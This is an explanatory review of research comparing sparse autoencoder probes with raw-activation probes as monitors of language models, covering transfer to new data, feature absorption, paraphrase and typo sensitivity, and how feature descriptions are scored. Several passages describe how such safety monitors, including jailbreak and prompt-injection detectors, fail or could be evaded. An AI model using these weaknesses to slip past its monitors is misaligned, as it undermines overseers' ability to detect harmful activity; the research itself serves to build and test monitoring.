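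The number of features may matter more for some concepts than for others. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that signs of toxicity in several languages are spread over many features, so selecting only a few loses part of the signal. A single feature is enough to recognize the phrase "living room" in English. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since the studies also differ in their classifiers, features and baselines.

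Tillman and Mossing, whose result was more favorable to SAE probes, used a much larger autoencoder than Delisle and Tan did, trained on far more text. Their passages were also long, so pooling had more tokens to draw on than it would in a short headline. But their raw probe read only the last token, as it did in the comparison by Gallifant and colleagues, so pooling alone may account for part of the SAE probe's lead.

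## Do sparse autoencoder probes hold up when the data change?

More often than not, sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes do no better than raw probes when the data change. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, for example, the SAE probe generalized worse than the raw probe in two of four comparisons. Two companies have reported clear exceptions. Many researchers had expected SAE probes to generalize better, because robustness was one of the main arguments for using sparse features.

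### The argument for robustness

Any reasonable probe trained on enough examples ignores patterns that exist only in its training passages. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reason that if two such probes do equally well on familiar data but differ on new data, one probably relies more on spurious correlations.

A raw probe can give a small weight to each of many such patterns, which together may separate the classes. A probe limited to ten features can combine far fewer of them. If one of the ten features stands for physical assault, that feature should get most of the weight. A method's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias.

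The argument works only if the target concept is a simple combination of a few features. Smith and colleagues at first expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity.

### A test on harmful requests

They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turned some harmful-looking texts into harmless requests, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The training set had 4,046 examples. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that did not occur in training.

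The raw probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No probe on a single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and were nearly perfect on held-out familiar examples, but they did distinctly worse on the new data, contrary to the robustness argument.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders missed concepts specific to conversations because the training text had not included the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on such replies closed about half the gap between their probes and the raw probe. Training new autoencoders entirely on chat data worked about as well.

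They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which includes the contribution of every active feature. On familiar test data, using the reconstruction instead of the original activation lowered AUROC by at most 0.0024. On the new data, it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. So the limit on the number of features can't be the only problem. The autoencoder also discards information that matters when the data change. A developer who tests only on familiar data would miss this loss, because it hardly matters there.

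Smith and colleagues suggest four possible explanations for the poor transfer:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder would not help.
- It may be a simple function of a few concepts that the autoencoder has learned imprecisely.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the autoencoder, so the probe has to approximate them with other features.
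- The autoencoder may represent spurious patterns as well as it represents the true signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

They suspect a mixture of these. Better training could fix imprecise or missing features, but not a concept that is complicated to begin with.

This test could show that SAE probes were worse, but it could hardly show that they were better, since no method can improve much on 0.999. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE features to find some spurious patterns in the training data and remove them, which probably helped the raw probe too.

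### New languages, names and combinations

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that raw probes transferred better than autoencoder probes. They tested both on eight datasets with 300 shifted examples each. Six used translations, altered names or cartoon characters, and the other two were more extreme versions of tasks about grammar and logical entailment. The researchers chose the autoencoder because descriptions of its features were available online. Its L0 was 114, and a higher L0 generally made their autoencoder probes better, so another autoencoder might have narrowed the gap.

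A single feature detects the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", does not include this limitation.

To test whether spurious features were to blame, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank the top eight features for each of three tasks by relevance, based on the features' descriptions. They then dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for the entailment task. They concluded that the third task, recognizing politicians, needed all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so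 the main problem was probably that the relevant features themselves failed to transfer, rather than that the probes used spurious ones.

In other cases, an autoencoder has a feature that would transfer, but researchers can't tell which one from the training data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected features using 2,000 reading-comprehension questions and tested them on other kinds of question, such as equations with an undefined variable. On reading-comprehension questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a raw probe.

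Both methods' performance varied widely on new questions. Some features did well on questions about celebrities, where the raw probe did badly, but did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. At an earlier layer, the autoencoder had good features for several of the new datasets, but selecting features with the reading-comprehension questions had missed them. Probes with more features were more accurate on familiar questions but did not beat the best single feature on new ones.

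Experiments on artificial activations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* suggest that the autoencoder's feature directions are the weak point. In these experiments, the label depends on one concept, which appears alongside different concepts in training and testing. A monitor would face a similar change if every violent passage in its training data also contained insults, but later ones did not. When the true directions were used, searching for the best feature values for each activation gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts.

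Using directions it learned itself, the search method reached 92% accuracy for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a probe on raw activations, so a robust sparse monitor seems possible in principle. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with the more careful search hardly helped, because many of the autoencoder's directions were wrong. With thousands of concepts, the search method also failed to learn the right directions. The tests on real language models used only familiar data, so they don't show whether the same weakness explains failures there.

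### Two favorable results

Bricken and colleagues tested their bioweapons classifiers on synthetic prompts translated into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into other text encodings. On these prompts, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90, a larger gap than on the original prompts. In one example, the raw classifier gave a question about recovering from pneumonia different labels in normal spelling and in texting shorthand, while the feature classifier labelled both versions harmless.

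This seems to contradict the "living room" result, but the tests differ. Bricken and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on a mix dominated by biology text, and their classifier could choose from all its features, so it didn't depend on one feature working in every language. The raw-activation baseline may also have been weak, if it used the pooled raw coordinates that Kantamneni and colleagues criticized. On prompts written by people, another change from the synthetic training data, raw activations did slightly better than features with Claude 3 Sonnet.

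Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the only favorable result from a deployed system. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on a monitor to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The developers trained the monitor only on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy, but it had to work on real ones.

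A separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message in sections of up to 128 tokens. An autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on English and Japanese web text, encodes the activation at each token. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then assigns each token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none. The monitor doesn't pool the tokens because it has to locate the personal data.

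Goodfire compared this SAE probe with a probe on raw activations, attention probes on both raw activations and SAE features, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model that it fine-tuned for the task. It measured recall because missing personal data was the most serious error. On real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than all the other probes. The raw probe without attention lost far more recall than the SAE probe between synthetic and real messages, while the attention probes came closer to the SAE probe.

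DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when predictions had to cover exactly the right tokens, and did better when they had to cover only half of them. The result is therefore evidence for using sparse features instead of raw activations, but not for using them instead of a fine-tuned text classifier. Part of Goodfire's case for probes is that they are flexible and inexpensive.

The SAE probe also generally did better than the raw probe when Goodfire mislabelled the category of 1% to 50% of the personal-data tokens in training. Kantamneni and colleagues had found the opposite with mislabelled data. The type of classifier may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Goodfire's label-noise experiments used random forests, which are made of decision trees that usually split the data on one input at a time. This suits features, which ideally each have a separate meaning, but not the coordinates of a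 raw activation. When Bricken and colleagues used decision trees, features likewise outperformed raw activations, but both did worse than with logistic regression. Goodfire's main comparison is less open to this objection because it included attention probes, which weigh all the coordinates together.

Goodfire suggests four reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts earlier studies tested. Goodfire's autoencoder had eight features per activation coordinate, while earlier ones mostly had 32. Very large autoencoders may split a concept into narrow features that transfer poorly. The monitor also labelled single tokens instead of whole prompts. Finally, many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support.

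Some of Goodfire's results support the last reason. On synthetic data, the SAE probe outperformed the raw probe in Japanese and in mixed-language text, but not in English alone. However, the Japanese test also used a different version of the model and a different autoencoder.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran a broader test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary messages. After merging two of them, he trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

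A raw probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, but only 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so in cross-validation a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from.

The SAE probe's AUROC on left-out datasets was 0.838. At a fixed threshold, it was more accurate than the raw probe on 9 of the 17 datasets, but on a large set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, it got only 26% of the prompts right, compared with 63% for the raw probe. Excluding that dataset raises the SAE probe's average accuracy from 74.5% to 82.5% and the raw probe's from 81.8% to 85.0%.

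On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate than the raw probe (76.2% compared with 68.3%). But the raw probe's AUROC on that model was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama. It ranked the prompts well, so its low accuracy probably came from a threshold that didn't suit the new datasets. The SAE probe's lead may therefore be due more to thresholds than to any difference in how well the two probes separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

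Fomin also measured how much each SAE feature's importance depends on a particular dataset. If wⱼ is feature j's weight after training on every dataset and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, then its retention is:

rⱼ = the lowest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.03, so almost all its importance comes from that dataset. Fomin calls features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts. They make up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. On Llama, the share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff.

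Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from SAE features, compared with 86.4% from raw activations at the same layer. This fits one explanation that Smith and colleagues proposed, that an autoencoder can represent both spurious patterns and the true signal.

Shortcut features can't fully explain which probe transfers better, because the SAE probe beat the raw probe on the model with more of them. Deleting these features also made little difference. Removing 14 on Llama changed AUROC by 0.001, and removing 22 on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Other features seem to carry the same information. Six other standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets, changed accuracy on Llama by between −1.75 and +0.4 points.

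Bricken and colleagues also retrained their classifier without a feature for academic formatting, which it had associated with harmlessness. Performance stayed the same on human-written prompts and fell on most of the synthetic sets. Deletion is more promising when developers know in advance which features to delete. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a classifier learns to predict professions from data where profession is correlated with gender. Researchers then set the gender features to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. But an operator who collects prompts from many sources usually has no full list of the differences between them.

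Good results on a new dataset also don't guarantee that a monitor will work against people who deliberately try to evade it.

### When neither probe transfers

Hallucinations, meaning answers that are false or lack support in the supplied text, are even harder to detect. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarization and writing text from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task and about half of its responses to the others. A rule that flags every response to the structured-data task without examining it has an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal processing.

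The probes learned something beyond the type of task, since within question answering alone, a probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.69 and an SAE probe 0.71. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained on RAGTruth and tested on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, the AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.48, about the same as guessing. The probes also didn't transfer reliably from one RAGTruth task to another. If the training labels don't lead a probe to a signal that is also present in the new data, switching from raw activations to sparse features is unlikely to help.

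### Which conditions favor which probe

The table compares the changes in data. Decimals are AUROCs and percentages are accuracies.

| Study | Change in the data | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | New requests and jailbreaks | 0.999 | Lower |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Translations, altered names, harder examples | Better overall | Worse overall |
| Heindrich and colleagues | New kinds of unanswerable question | Varied widely | Varied widely |
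| Bricken and colleagues | New languages and encodings | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Goodfire | Synthetic to real messages | Lower recall | Higher recall |
| Fomin, Llama-3.1-8B | Left-out dataset | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Fomin, Gemma-3-27B | Left-out dataset | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| Fomin, Llama-3.3-70B | Left-out dataset | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth to SQuAD | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The favorable results, from Bricken and colleagues, Goodfire and Fomin, all came from classifiers that could draw on a large set of features, while the probes that did worst were limited to between one and a few dozen. So if sparse features do help with new data, it is probably not for the reason the original argument gave. Even with a large set of features, the same design did worse than the raw probe on both Llama models.

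The autoencoder's training text seems to matter more. Bricken and colleagues used extra biology text for a biology task, Goodfire used Japanese text for Japanese messages, and Smith and colleagues closed half their gap by adding conversations to the training text. But Tillman and Mossing also trained their autoencoder on conversations, and it transferred poorly to new languages.

The type of concept may matter too. Phone numbers and pathogen names can be recognized from particular digits or words, so a single feature can respond to them directly. But whether a request is harmful or a question is answerable depends on how the parts of the text fit together. Heindrich and colleagues similarly describe bioweapons classification as a mostly lexical task. Fomin's result on Gemma is an exception, since malicious prompts are at least as varied as harmful requests.

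Both companies with clearly favorable results used specially trained autoencoders, tested a concept tied to particular words, and compared against a raw-activation baseline with room for improvement. No study has varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which ones a developer would need to reproduce.

### Comparing each text with a set of anchors

Sparse features are not the only alternative to raw coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred reference texts, called anchors. Each anchor supplies one number, the angle between its activation v and the monitored text's activation u:

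angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

If the activation is (3, 4) and the two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, and the angles are 0.93 and 0.64 radians. Rotating all three vectors together or doubling the length of the activation leaves the angles unchanged. In the main version of the method, the researchers join the activations from all layers into one long vector, and a linear probe then uses 300 or 600 angles as its inputs. The method needs no autoencoder, and the model processes the anchors only once.

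On data like their training data, these anchored probes did about as well as raw probes overall. Bakker and Louizos then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on a related one, using the same model. The anchored probe was better at predicting the correct answers to multiple-choice questions in every test, by up to 0.131 AUROC. Another task was to predict from the start of a solution whether a model would solve a math problem. On a new set of problems, the anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.753, against 0.630 for the raw probe.

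Anchoring didn't help detect unsafe responses, the task closest to content monitoring. The average AUROC on new data was 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without. The raw probe used only one layer, so some of the gains on the other tasks may come from using all the layers rather than from the anchors.

An anchored probe can also work on a different model, since every model produces the same number of angles. Transferred probes kept at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, on average within each type of task. They also lost less accuracy than raw probes after fine-tuning. But transfer can fail without an obvious warning. Transferred probes for mathematical correctness had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785.

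When both the model and the data changed, safety probes had an AUROC of 0.796 when transferred from real conversations to curated prompts, but only 0.651 in the other direction. The real conversations were farther from the curated anchors than the curated prompts were from the conversational anchors. An operator may therefore need anchors that resemble the traffic it monitors, although the anchors don't need labels from the new model.

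## Do features keep firing when the same meaning is worded differently?

Features often keep firing when the same meaning is worded differently, but not reliably enough for a monitor to depend on a single feature. A feature for physical assault might be active on "Bob punches Joe" but not on "Bob's fist hit Joe", and a monitor built on that feature alone would miss the second passage. In one measured case, the "living room" feature is inactive on the French translation. A probe that combines hundreds of features is less likely to fail this way, because some features can make up for others that don't fire.

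### Splitting and absorption

A wide autoencoder often divides one concept among several narrow features, an effect called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". A probe that uses both features recognizes the letter much better than a probe that uses only one. Splitting therefore does little harm unless a probe leaves out some of the features.

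Absorption is harder to notice. Another feature seems to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on the token "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes a component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature strongly lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter, but not when the researchers had first removed the "starts with S" component. The activation still contained the first-letter information, but in a different feature.

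The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a general concept and a specific one have directions g and s, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose also that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. A token with both concepts has the activation g + s. Two separate features reconstruct it with values of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature with direction (g + s)/√2 reconstructs it equally well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a combined feature for the specific concept and a general feature that stays inactive whenever the combined one is active.

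Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the general concept's feature did not fire wherever the specific concept was present. They also found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

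In a violence monitor, a general feature might be inactive on "stabbed" because a feature for knife attacks fires instead. Someone who looked only at the texts on which the general feature is most active would miss this gap. Using pre-activations wouldn't help either, because the encoder has learned to cancel the general concept when the specific one is present. A raw probe along g avoids the problem, since g · (g + s) = 1, the same as for the general concept alone.

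### How often features miss texts that fit them

A feature has low sensitivity if it is inactive on many texts that resemble the ones that activate it. Absorption is one cause. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common low sensitivity is. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it is active. The method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a wrong description can't distort the result.

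In an autoencoder with one million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features scored well. But of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as clearly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were the problem, human judges compared 62 texts that had not activated a feature with excerpts that had. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% for real activating excerpts.

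These figures probably understate the problem for monitoring. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens, and features that often became inactive when the surrounding text was cut to about 20 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled passed both filters. The excluded features likely include those for rare harmful content and for intentions that become clear only over a long conversation.

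### Paraphrases and added adjectives

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 stay active when existing texts are paraphrased. In their widest autoencoder, with 12,288 features and k = 128, common features stayed active on 95.6% of paraphrases, while features active on only 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active on 58.5%.

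Under TopK, a feature can drop out because others overtake it, even if its own value barely changes. In one case, a rare feature ranked last of the 128 active features, 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, it fell to rank 155, so TopK set its value to zero. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A probe on pre-activations would avoid this sudden loss because it would register only the small change in the feature's value.

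Huang and colleagues found that increasing k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, although it made reconstruction more accurate. Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher sensitivity in autoencoders that have more active features per token. The results could conflict because Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before encoding them, while Tian and colleagues encoded individual tokens, which gives a feature several chances to be active. Neither result is a safe basis for choosing k for a monitor.

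Adding detail can also switch features off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active at a noun such as "shovel" with those active at the same noun in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original features should stay active, along with a new one for yellow. Autoencoders trained on artificial data could behave this way, but on real language models some of the noun's features became inactive. By the same logic, a feature active at "punches" in "Bob punches Joe" might be inactive in "Bob suddenly punches Joe".

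### Added context, labels and small edits

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) measured such changes more broadly, using 1,000 short prompts and 27 public autoencoders for eight language models. Mei and Ma altered each prompt in six ways and compared the features active at the same token before and after. The table gives examples for a sentence about Maya buying concert tickets. The last column shows the average share of originally active features that became inactive.

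| Change | Example | Features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 47% |
| Distracting context | A note about bicycles, to be ignored, comes first | 49% |
| Instruction | A request to restate and answer comes first | 45% |
| Format | The label "Prompt:" comes first | 48% |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 19% |
| Word swap | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 13% |

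New features also became active, in roughly equal numbers. Some of this turnover is legitimate, because a feature might represent a token's position in the text or the topic of the preceding sentence. But a monitor for violence should give the same result whether or not an unrelated sentence comes first, so it needs features that don't depend on position or the preceding topic.

### Typos and unfamiliar inputs

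Unfamiliar text tends to activate more features. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, using single characters as tokens so that a typo would not change how the model split the text. They then added one typo each to a growing share of the words and counted the distinct features active anywhere in the text. The count rose by nearly 30% when every word had a typo.

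This count is the number of nonzero values that a max-pooled SAE probe would receive. The extra features affect the probe's score only if they have nonzero weights, and a probe with many nonzero weights is more likely to include some of them.

Typos also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had typos. Some of the damage therefore occurs in the language model itself, and switching to a raw probe would not undo it. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features largely spurious. This is convincing for the small model, which had never seen a typo, but Llama may have learned features that correctly represent misspellings.

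They combine the two signs of unfamiliar text, poor reconstruction and unusual features, into an energy score:

energy = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error in training and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on 0.1% adds 6.9 times its value. In the small model, the average energy was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half the words had typos. An operator could use high energy as a warning that a probe's result may be unreliable, but this would miss many milder cases, because the energies of texts with typos in 20% of their words overlapped considerably with those of clean texts.

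### Why a wider dictionary can make a probe brittle

Splitting and absorption both increase with width, and average sensitivity falls. Tian and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with one million. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven autoencoder designs they compared, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which researchers developed partly to prevent problems with scaling. Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect when they held k fixed, but their GPT-2 autoencoders had at most 12,288 features. On Gemma-2-9B, increasing the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered the sensitivity of rare features slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

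A wide dictionary is riskiest when there are few labeled passages. Suppose an autoencoder splits violence into 20 narrow features, each covering 5% of violent passages. With 10 violent training passages, each feature has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of appearing in none of them. About 12 of the 20 features would get no weight, and the probe would miss the kinds of violence they cover. With 200 violent passages, all 20 features would almost certainly appear. A smaller dictionary with one general violence feature could need only a handful of violent passages.

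The narrow features that do appear may still rank below irrelevant ones when a developer sorts features by the difference between their average activations on violent and harmless passages. A relevant feature that is active on one of the 10 violent passages has a smaller difference than an equally strong, irrelevant feature that happens to be active on three of them and on no harmless ones. With 512,000 features to choose from, such coincidences are likely.

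Ng's guarantee for the L1 penalty assumes that only a few inputs are relevant, so it doesn't remove this risk. A raw probe may do better if the different kinds of violence share a direction, because examples of some kinds would then help it detect the others.

The evidence for this argument is limited. Goodfire didn't separately test whether its small dictionary helped at Rakuten, and dictionary width hardly mattered in Kantamneni and colleagues' last-token tests.

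### Can better training make features more stable?

Absorption arises when concepts occur together, so breaking up those combinations during training might reduce it. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of the tokens in each text with "..." before Pythia-160M or Gemma 2 2B processed it, then trained autoencoders on the resulting activations.

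With about 20 active features per token, masking raised an absorption score, where higher means less absorption, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma. It also improved the probes' average result on the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma. Probes trained on raw activations still did better on both models.

The benefits of masking were less consistent when more features were active per token. On Gemma, masking made absorption slightly worse at 80 and 160 active features. All of these autoencoders had only 4,096 features, so the results don't show whether masking helps at the widths where absorption is most common. On Pythia, masking more tokens reduced absorption further but made reconstruction less accurate.

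Huang and colleagues instead added a training loss that, when features are active on a text, keeps them ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On new GPT-2 texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely reduced reconstruction accuracy. It made no real difference on Gemma-2-9B, where fewer inputs had many features near the cutoff.

Retraining an autoencoder also changes which features it has. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random starting point changes. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to persist, while rare ones vary. An operator who replaces an autoencoder therefore has to reselect the features and refit the probe.

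### One feature or many

If a monitor uses one feature that is inactive on 10% of paraphrases, it misses that 10%. If it instead used 20 features, each independently inactive on 10% of paraphrases, and flagged a text when at least 10 were active, it would miss fewer than one paraphrase in a million. Real features are less independent because the encoder computes them all from the same activation, which a typo or an unfamiliar phrase changes.

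Mei and Ma trained safety probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, using 415 features on Gemma 3 4B and 862 on Llama 3.1 8B, and then applied the six changes to the test prompts. AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every case, even though some of the changes typically switch off nearly half of the active features. But 4.2% to 9.5% of the probes' decisions changed, so a monitor can keep nearly the same AUROC while giving different answers to different versions of the same request.

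The number of features that switch off is a poor predictor of how many decisions change. On Llama, punctuation edits changed 7.1% of decisions and format labels changed 6.9%, although punctuation usually disturbs far fewer features. Whether a decision changes depends on how large the affected features' weights are, whether their effects cancel out, and how close the original score was to the threshold.

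A small group of features caused many of the errors on altered prompts. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features per case that changed strongly and in a consistent direction. Resetting these features to their values on the original prompt corrected about 72% of the errors. On average, the selected features contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the features with the largest weights. Checking only the most heavily weighted features could therefore miss the ones that make a monitor unstable.

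These probes used features at a single token. Max-pooling across tokens also makes a miss less likely, because a passage often expresses the same thing more than once. If a violence feature has an 85% chance of firing at each of three violent words, and the chances are independent, it fails to fire at all three only 0.3% of the time. Pooling doesn't help when a passage has only one violent word, or when absorption stops the feature from firing on every violent word. In the absorption case, a pooled probe with many features can still detect the passage if it also gives weight to the more specific features that fire instead, which requires training examples that contain them. People can also disrupt features deliberately.

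## Can a person read what the monitor is doing?

A person can read a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe as a list of weighted features with short descriptions, and such lists have helped researchers find faults in their training data. But some descriptions are wrong, and even a correct one doesn't show how the monitor will behave on new data or why the model behaves as it does.

When a violence monitor flags a harmless message, the operator may want to know which features raised the score, which requires accurate descriptions of those features. The operator may also want to know whether the monitor learned a flaw in its training data, for instance because all the violent examples came from one website. A third question is whether the features that raised the score also influence what the model writes, which requires experiments on the model itself. Researchers use "interpretability" for all three,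 but the evidence is strongest for finding flaws in data.

### How features get their descriptions

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model describe them. In an early version of this procedure, from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the researchers recorded a feature's value at every token of up to 50,000 text fragments and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then suggested an explanation of when the feature fires.

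GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the feature's value at each token of ten other fragments, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Researchers call this scoring method simulation.

Two other methods use yes-or-no judgments. In detection, a language model reads the description and decides whether each text activates the feature. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

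Comparing a description's fuzzing and detection scores can show that it is incomplete. For example, a feature might fire on "punch" only in accounts of fights, but be described as just "the word punch". That description could score well in fuzzing because the marked tokens fit it, but it would score worse in detection because the language model would also select recipes for fruit punch. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using both scores for this reason.

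*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a newer version of this method to a detector of AI-written text. For each feature, the researchers group documents by the feature's highest value in the document, with a separate group for documents where it is inactive. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads snippets from across the groups and writes a description of at most 20 words. It then uses the description to predict which group each of 50 documents came from. Because the snippets include weak activations, the description is less likely to cover only the strongest ones.

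### Why weighting by firing frequency changes the score

Researchers often summarize an autoencoder's interpretability by averaging the scores of its features. Smith and colleagues point out that this gives a feature active on one token in 10,000 as much influence as one active on every fifth token. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency. If feature i has score sᵢ and is active on a share pᵢ of tokens, the two averages over M features are:

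uniform average = Σ sᵢ / M

weighted average = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Suppose that 990 features have an interpretability score of 0.9 and are each active on 0.01% of tokens, while ten have a score of 0.1 and are each active on 20%. The average score is 0.89 if every feature counts equally, but 0.14 if features are weighted by how often they are active. The ten features that are hard to understand account for most of the activity on a typical token, even though most features are easy to understand.

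Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly every feature represents a particular pair of adjacent tokens, and the few remaining features alone reconstruct the activation. Such an autoencoder would have an excellent average score if every feature were weighted equally, but would be almost useless for understanding the model.

In their own autoencoders, frequent features tended to have lower scores. The weighted average also usually fell as the number of active features per token (L0) rose. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders with a higher L0 made better probes, so a developer may have to choose between accuracy and readability.

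Neither average is ideal for judging a monitor. A feature for nerve agents might almost never fire in ordinary text but still determine whether the monitor flags a dangerous request. An operator therefore needs to check the particular features the probe uses.

### How far to trust the scores

A feature's score can depend heavily on details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the description and the description's wording. On the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

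On three of the four scores tested, including simulation and detection, the ten best features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. An operator who built a monitor from the highest-scoring features might therefore select largely different ones after drawing a new sample.

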